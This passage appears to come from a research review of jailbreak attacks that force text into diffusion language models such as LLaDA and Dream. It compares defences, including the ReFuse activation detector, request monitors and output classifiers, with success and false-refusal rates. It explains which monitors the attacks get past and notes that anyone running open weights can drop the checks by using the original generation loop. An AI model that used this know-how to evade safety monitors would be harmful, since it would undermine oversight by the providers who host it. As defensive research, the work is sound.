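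When the defence did not blank out the prompt, DIJA succeeded 82.0% of the time on LLaDA, almost as often as with no defence. A result from Singh helps to explain why. When Singh blanked out the first 20 positions of LLaDA's answers partway through generation and inserted nothing, only 4.4% of the attacks succeeded, because the model wrote its refusal again. A model that rewrites its answer tends to return to whatever the remaining text implies, which is still compliance if the attacker's template stays in place.

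The method increased LLaDA's computation by 19.5%. Checking every block instead of only the first raised the increase to 39.4% and lowered DIJA's success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, according to one judge. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose slightly on the LLaDA models and fell from 33% to 24% on Dream. However, any attempt at an answer counts as compliance in this test, even an irrelevant one. If the method flags a harmless request, the person could receive an answer based on a fifth of their words, and it would still count as compliance.

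### Detection before the first token

A service can also decide whether to refuse before the diffusion model writes anything. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, built a detector called ReFuse that combines two simple classifiers. One reads the model's activations for the prompt alone. The other reads the activations at the blank answer positions before the first denoising step. Although these positions contain no words yet, their activations already depend on the prompt. Each classifier gives a harm score between 0 and 1, and the service refuses if

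λ · prompt score + (1 − λ) · blank score ≥ τ

If both had equal weight and the threshold were 0.5, a prompt score of 0.10 and a blank score of 0.95 would lead to a refusal, because their average is 0.525. Hazimeh and colleagues trained and tuned the detector on 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. They then measured attack success with each score alone and with both:

| Model and attack | No defence | Prompt score | Blank score | Both |
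|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 67.2% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Dream, PAD | 39.4% | 4.4% | 37.8% | 2.8% |
| Dream, DIJA | 94.3% | 79.4% | 44.0% | 22.9% |

The average success rate of the study's nine attacks on LLaDA fell from 63.3% to 3.3%. Of these attacks, only PAD and DIJA fix text among the blanks. The attack that Hazimeh and colleagues call "Prefill" adds a phrase to the prompt, so its low success rate is not evidence about forced openings. In the same tests, DIJA succeeded 94.3% of the time on LLaDA with DiffuGuard in place.

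The blank score also suggests that fixed text does not stop a diffusion model from recognising harm. DIJA's templates lower LLaDA's tendency to refuse before decoding begins, but the classifier still caught most of these attacks from the activations at the blanks. The classifier detects more than an upcoming refusal, since the median blank score was 0.998 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. This fits the finding that left-to-right models still represent harm after a prefill. The signal is less reliable on Dream, where 44% of DIJA attacks still succeeded when the blank score was the only check.

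ReFuse wrongly refused four of 540 ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on LLaDA (0.7%). At that rate, a service that receives a million such questions a day would refuse about 7,400. With ReFuse, refusals on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 15.6% on LLaDA and from 28.3% to 33.3% on Dream. None of these tests measured how often ReFuse refuses harmless templates.

ReFuse adds little time because generation already includes a pass over the blanks. It needs only one extra pass over the prompt, compared with 128 denoising steps in these tests. Without the extra pass, DIJA succeeded 26.9% of the time on LLaDA, and the detector wrongly refused 4.6% of ordinary questions, so the time saved is hardly worthwhile. When an attacker adapted to the detector over nine rounds, at least one attempt succeeded for 11.1% of the harmful goals.

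### Fixed words that the model would not have chosen

Another possible check is to hide each fixed token, ask the model what it would have written there, and compare. For a fixed token v at position i, its surprise is

surprise = −log p(v at position i | request, other visible text)

A compliant opening to a harmful request should have a high surprise value because the model would probably refuse, but many harmless edits have high surprise values too. In "The cat sleeps on the old red □", the model might give "sofa" a probability of 0.6 and "roof" 0.002, so their surprise values are about 0.5 and 6.2. People often fix a word like "roof" because they want a different sentence from the one the model would probably write.

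A check based on surprise alone would therefore flag many legitimate edits. A narrower check could raise an alarm only if the model would have predicted a refusal word at the fixed position, which should be rare when someone edits a story or fills in an invoice. It might still flag a nurse who edits a leaflet about overdoses. To measure the false alarms, researchers would need a large set of real edits, including some on sensitive subjects, as well as attacks.

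A company that hosts the model already knows which tokens the user has fixed, because they arrive with the request. It therefore gains little from detecting inserted text and needs to know whether the text serves a harmful purpose. Detecting insertion matters more if someone can change the answer between denoising steps. Singh reports that a check for such changes caught only 14% of attacks. Singh attributes the check to DiffuGuard, but Li and colleagues' DiffuGuard algorithm does not contain it, so the figure does not measure how well DiffuGuard's alarm works.

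### Monitors that read only the request

Tokens that an attacker fixes in the answer cannot affect a monitor that never receives them. A separate classifier such as Llama Guard can read the user's message alone, whatever kind of model writes the answer. A monitor can also read the model's activations for the request, but a diffusion model must then process the request in a separate pass, without the partly filled answer.

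PAD puts its connecting words in the answer, so the classifier behind ReFuse's prompt score receives an ordinary harmful request and blocks nearly all of these attacks. In Hazimeh and colleagues' version of DIJA, the template is part of the prompt that the classifier reads, and 63.4% of attacks on LLaDA get past it. A provider might block many more of these attacks by checking the user's request separately from the template.

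When Kwon used the harm probe as a monitor, it flagged every harmful AdvBench request and no ordinary instructions, but it did much worse on requests worded differently. Its average score was 0.97 for AdvBench requests but 0.49 for unsafe requests from XSTest, and it wrongly flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless questions. After Kwon trained the probe on harmful requests from more sources, it caught more harmful requests, but false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions rose to 64%.

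A request monitor also misses harm that is absent from the request. For example, "Complete this document" is a harmless instruction, but the fixed text may show that the document is about something harmful. Disguised requests are also hard to detect. Chua and colleagues found that rewriting prompts weakened the harm signal at the end of the prompt. Providers could check the request alone, so that the fixed text can't affect the result, and also check the request and fixed text together to catch harm that appears only in the fixed text.

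### Classifiers on the finished text

A classifier that reads the finished answer does not depend on the order in which the model wrote it, so it can treat a prefilled answer, a completed template and an ordinary answer the same way. It can also flag harm that the model did not recognise.

Providers such as Anthropic and DeepSeek already run filters that can stop a request or an answer regardless of whether the model refuses.

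The judges in attack studies give a rough idea of what such a classifier would catch, since they perform the same task. Li and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with people who reviewed 200 answers from each set:

| Answers without a defence | Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe | People rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| Dream, PAD | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA, disguised requests | 7.8% | 22.5% |

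If people also judged every answer the classifier flagged to be unsafe, it would have caught about 95%, 78% and 34% of the unsafe answers in the three rows. The true shares may differ, because people counted an answer as unsafe whenever the model did not try to refuse, even if the answer contained little harmful detail. Still, the classifier seems to do better on openly harmful text than on answers to disguised requests.

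Attacker-supplied text is less of a problem for a filter than for an experiment, because a service may want to block the complete harmful text regardless of who wrote which part. However, this blocking also hinders people with legitimate reasons to edit such text, such as moderators who summarise abusive messages.

A service that checks only finished answers has to hold back the text until the check is complete. It can release a left-to-right model's answer in pieces, but some harmful text may then reach the user before an alarm, as with Any-Depth Alignment. A diffusion model's unfinished answer has gaps, so a text classifier is probably most useful after each completed block. Signals from inside the model can be available sooner. In a model trained with A2D, for instance, the probability of the end marker can reveal a harmful request in the first denoising step.

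### Checks that only a host can enforce

All of these defences depend on who controls the software. A company that serves a model can apply them to every request, keep the activations and classifier scores private, and limit which positions users can fix. Hazimeh and colleagues assume that the defender is the company hosting the model.

Someone who downloads LLaDA or Dream gets the weights and can choose what code to run them with. DiffuGuard and Refusal-Aware Early Commitment change the generation loop, so this person can avoid both by running the original loop. They can also leave out the detector, the steering and any classifier on the request or the answer. The experiments used open-weight models, but the protection measured in them exists only where a host keeps the checks running.
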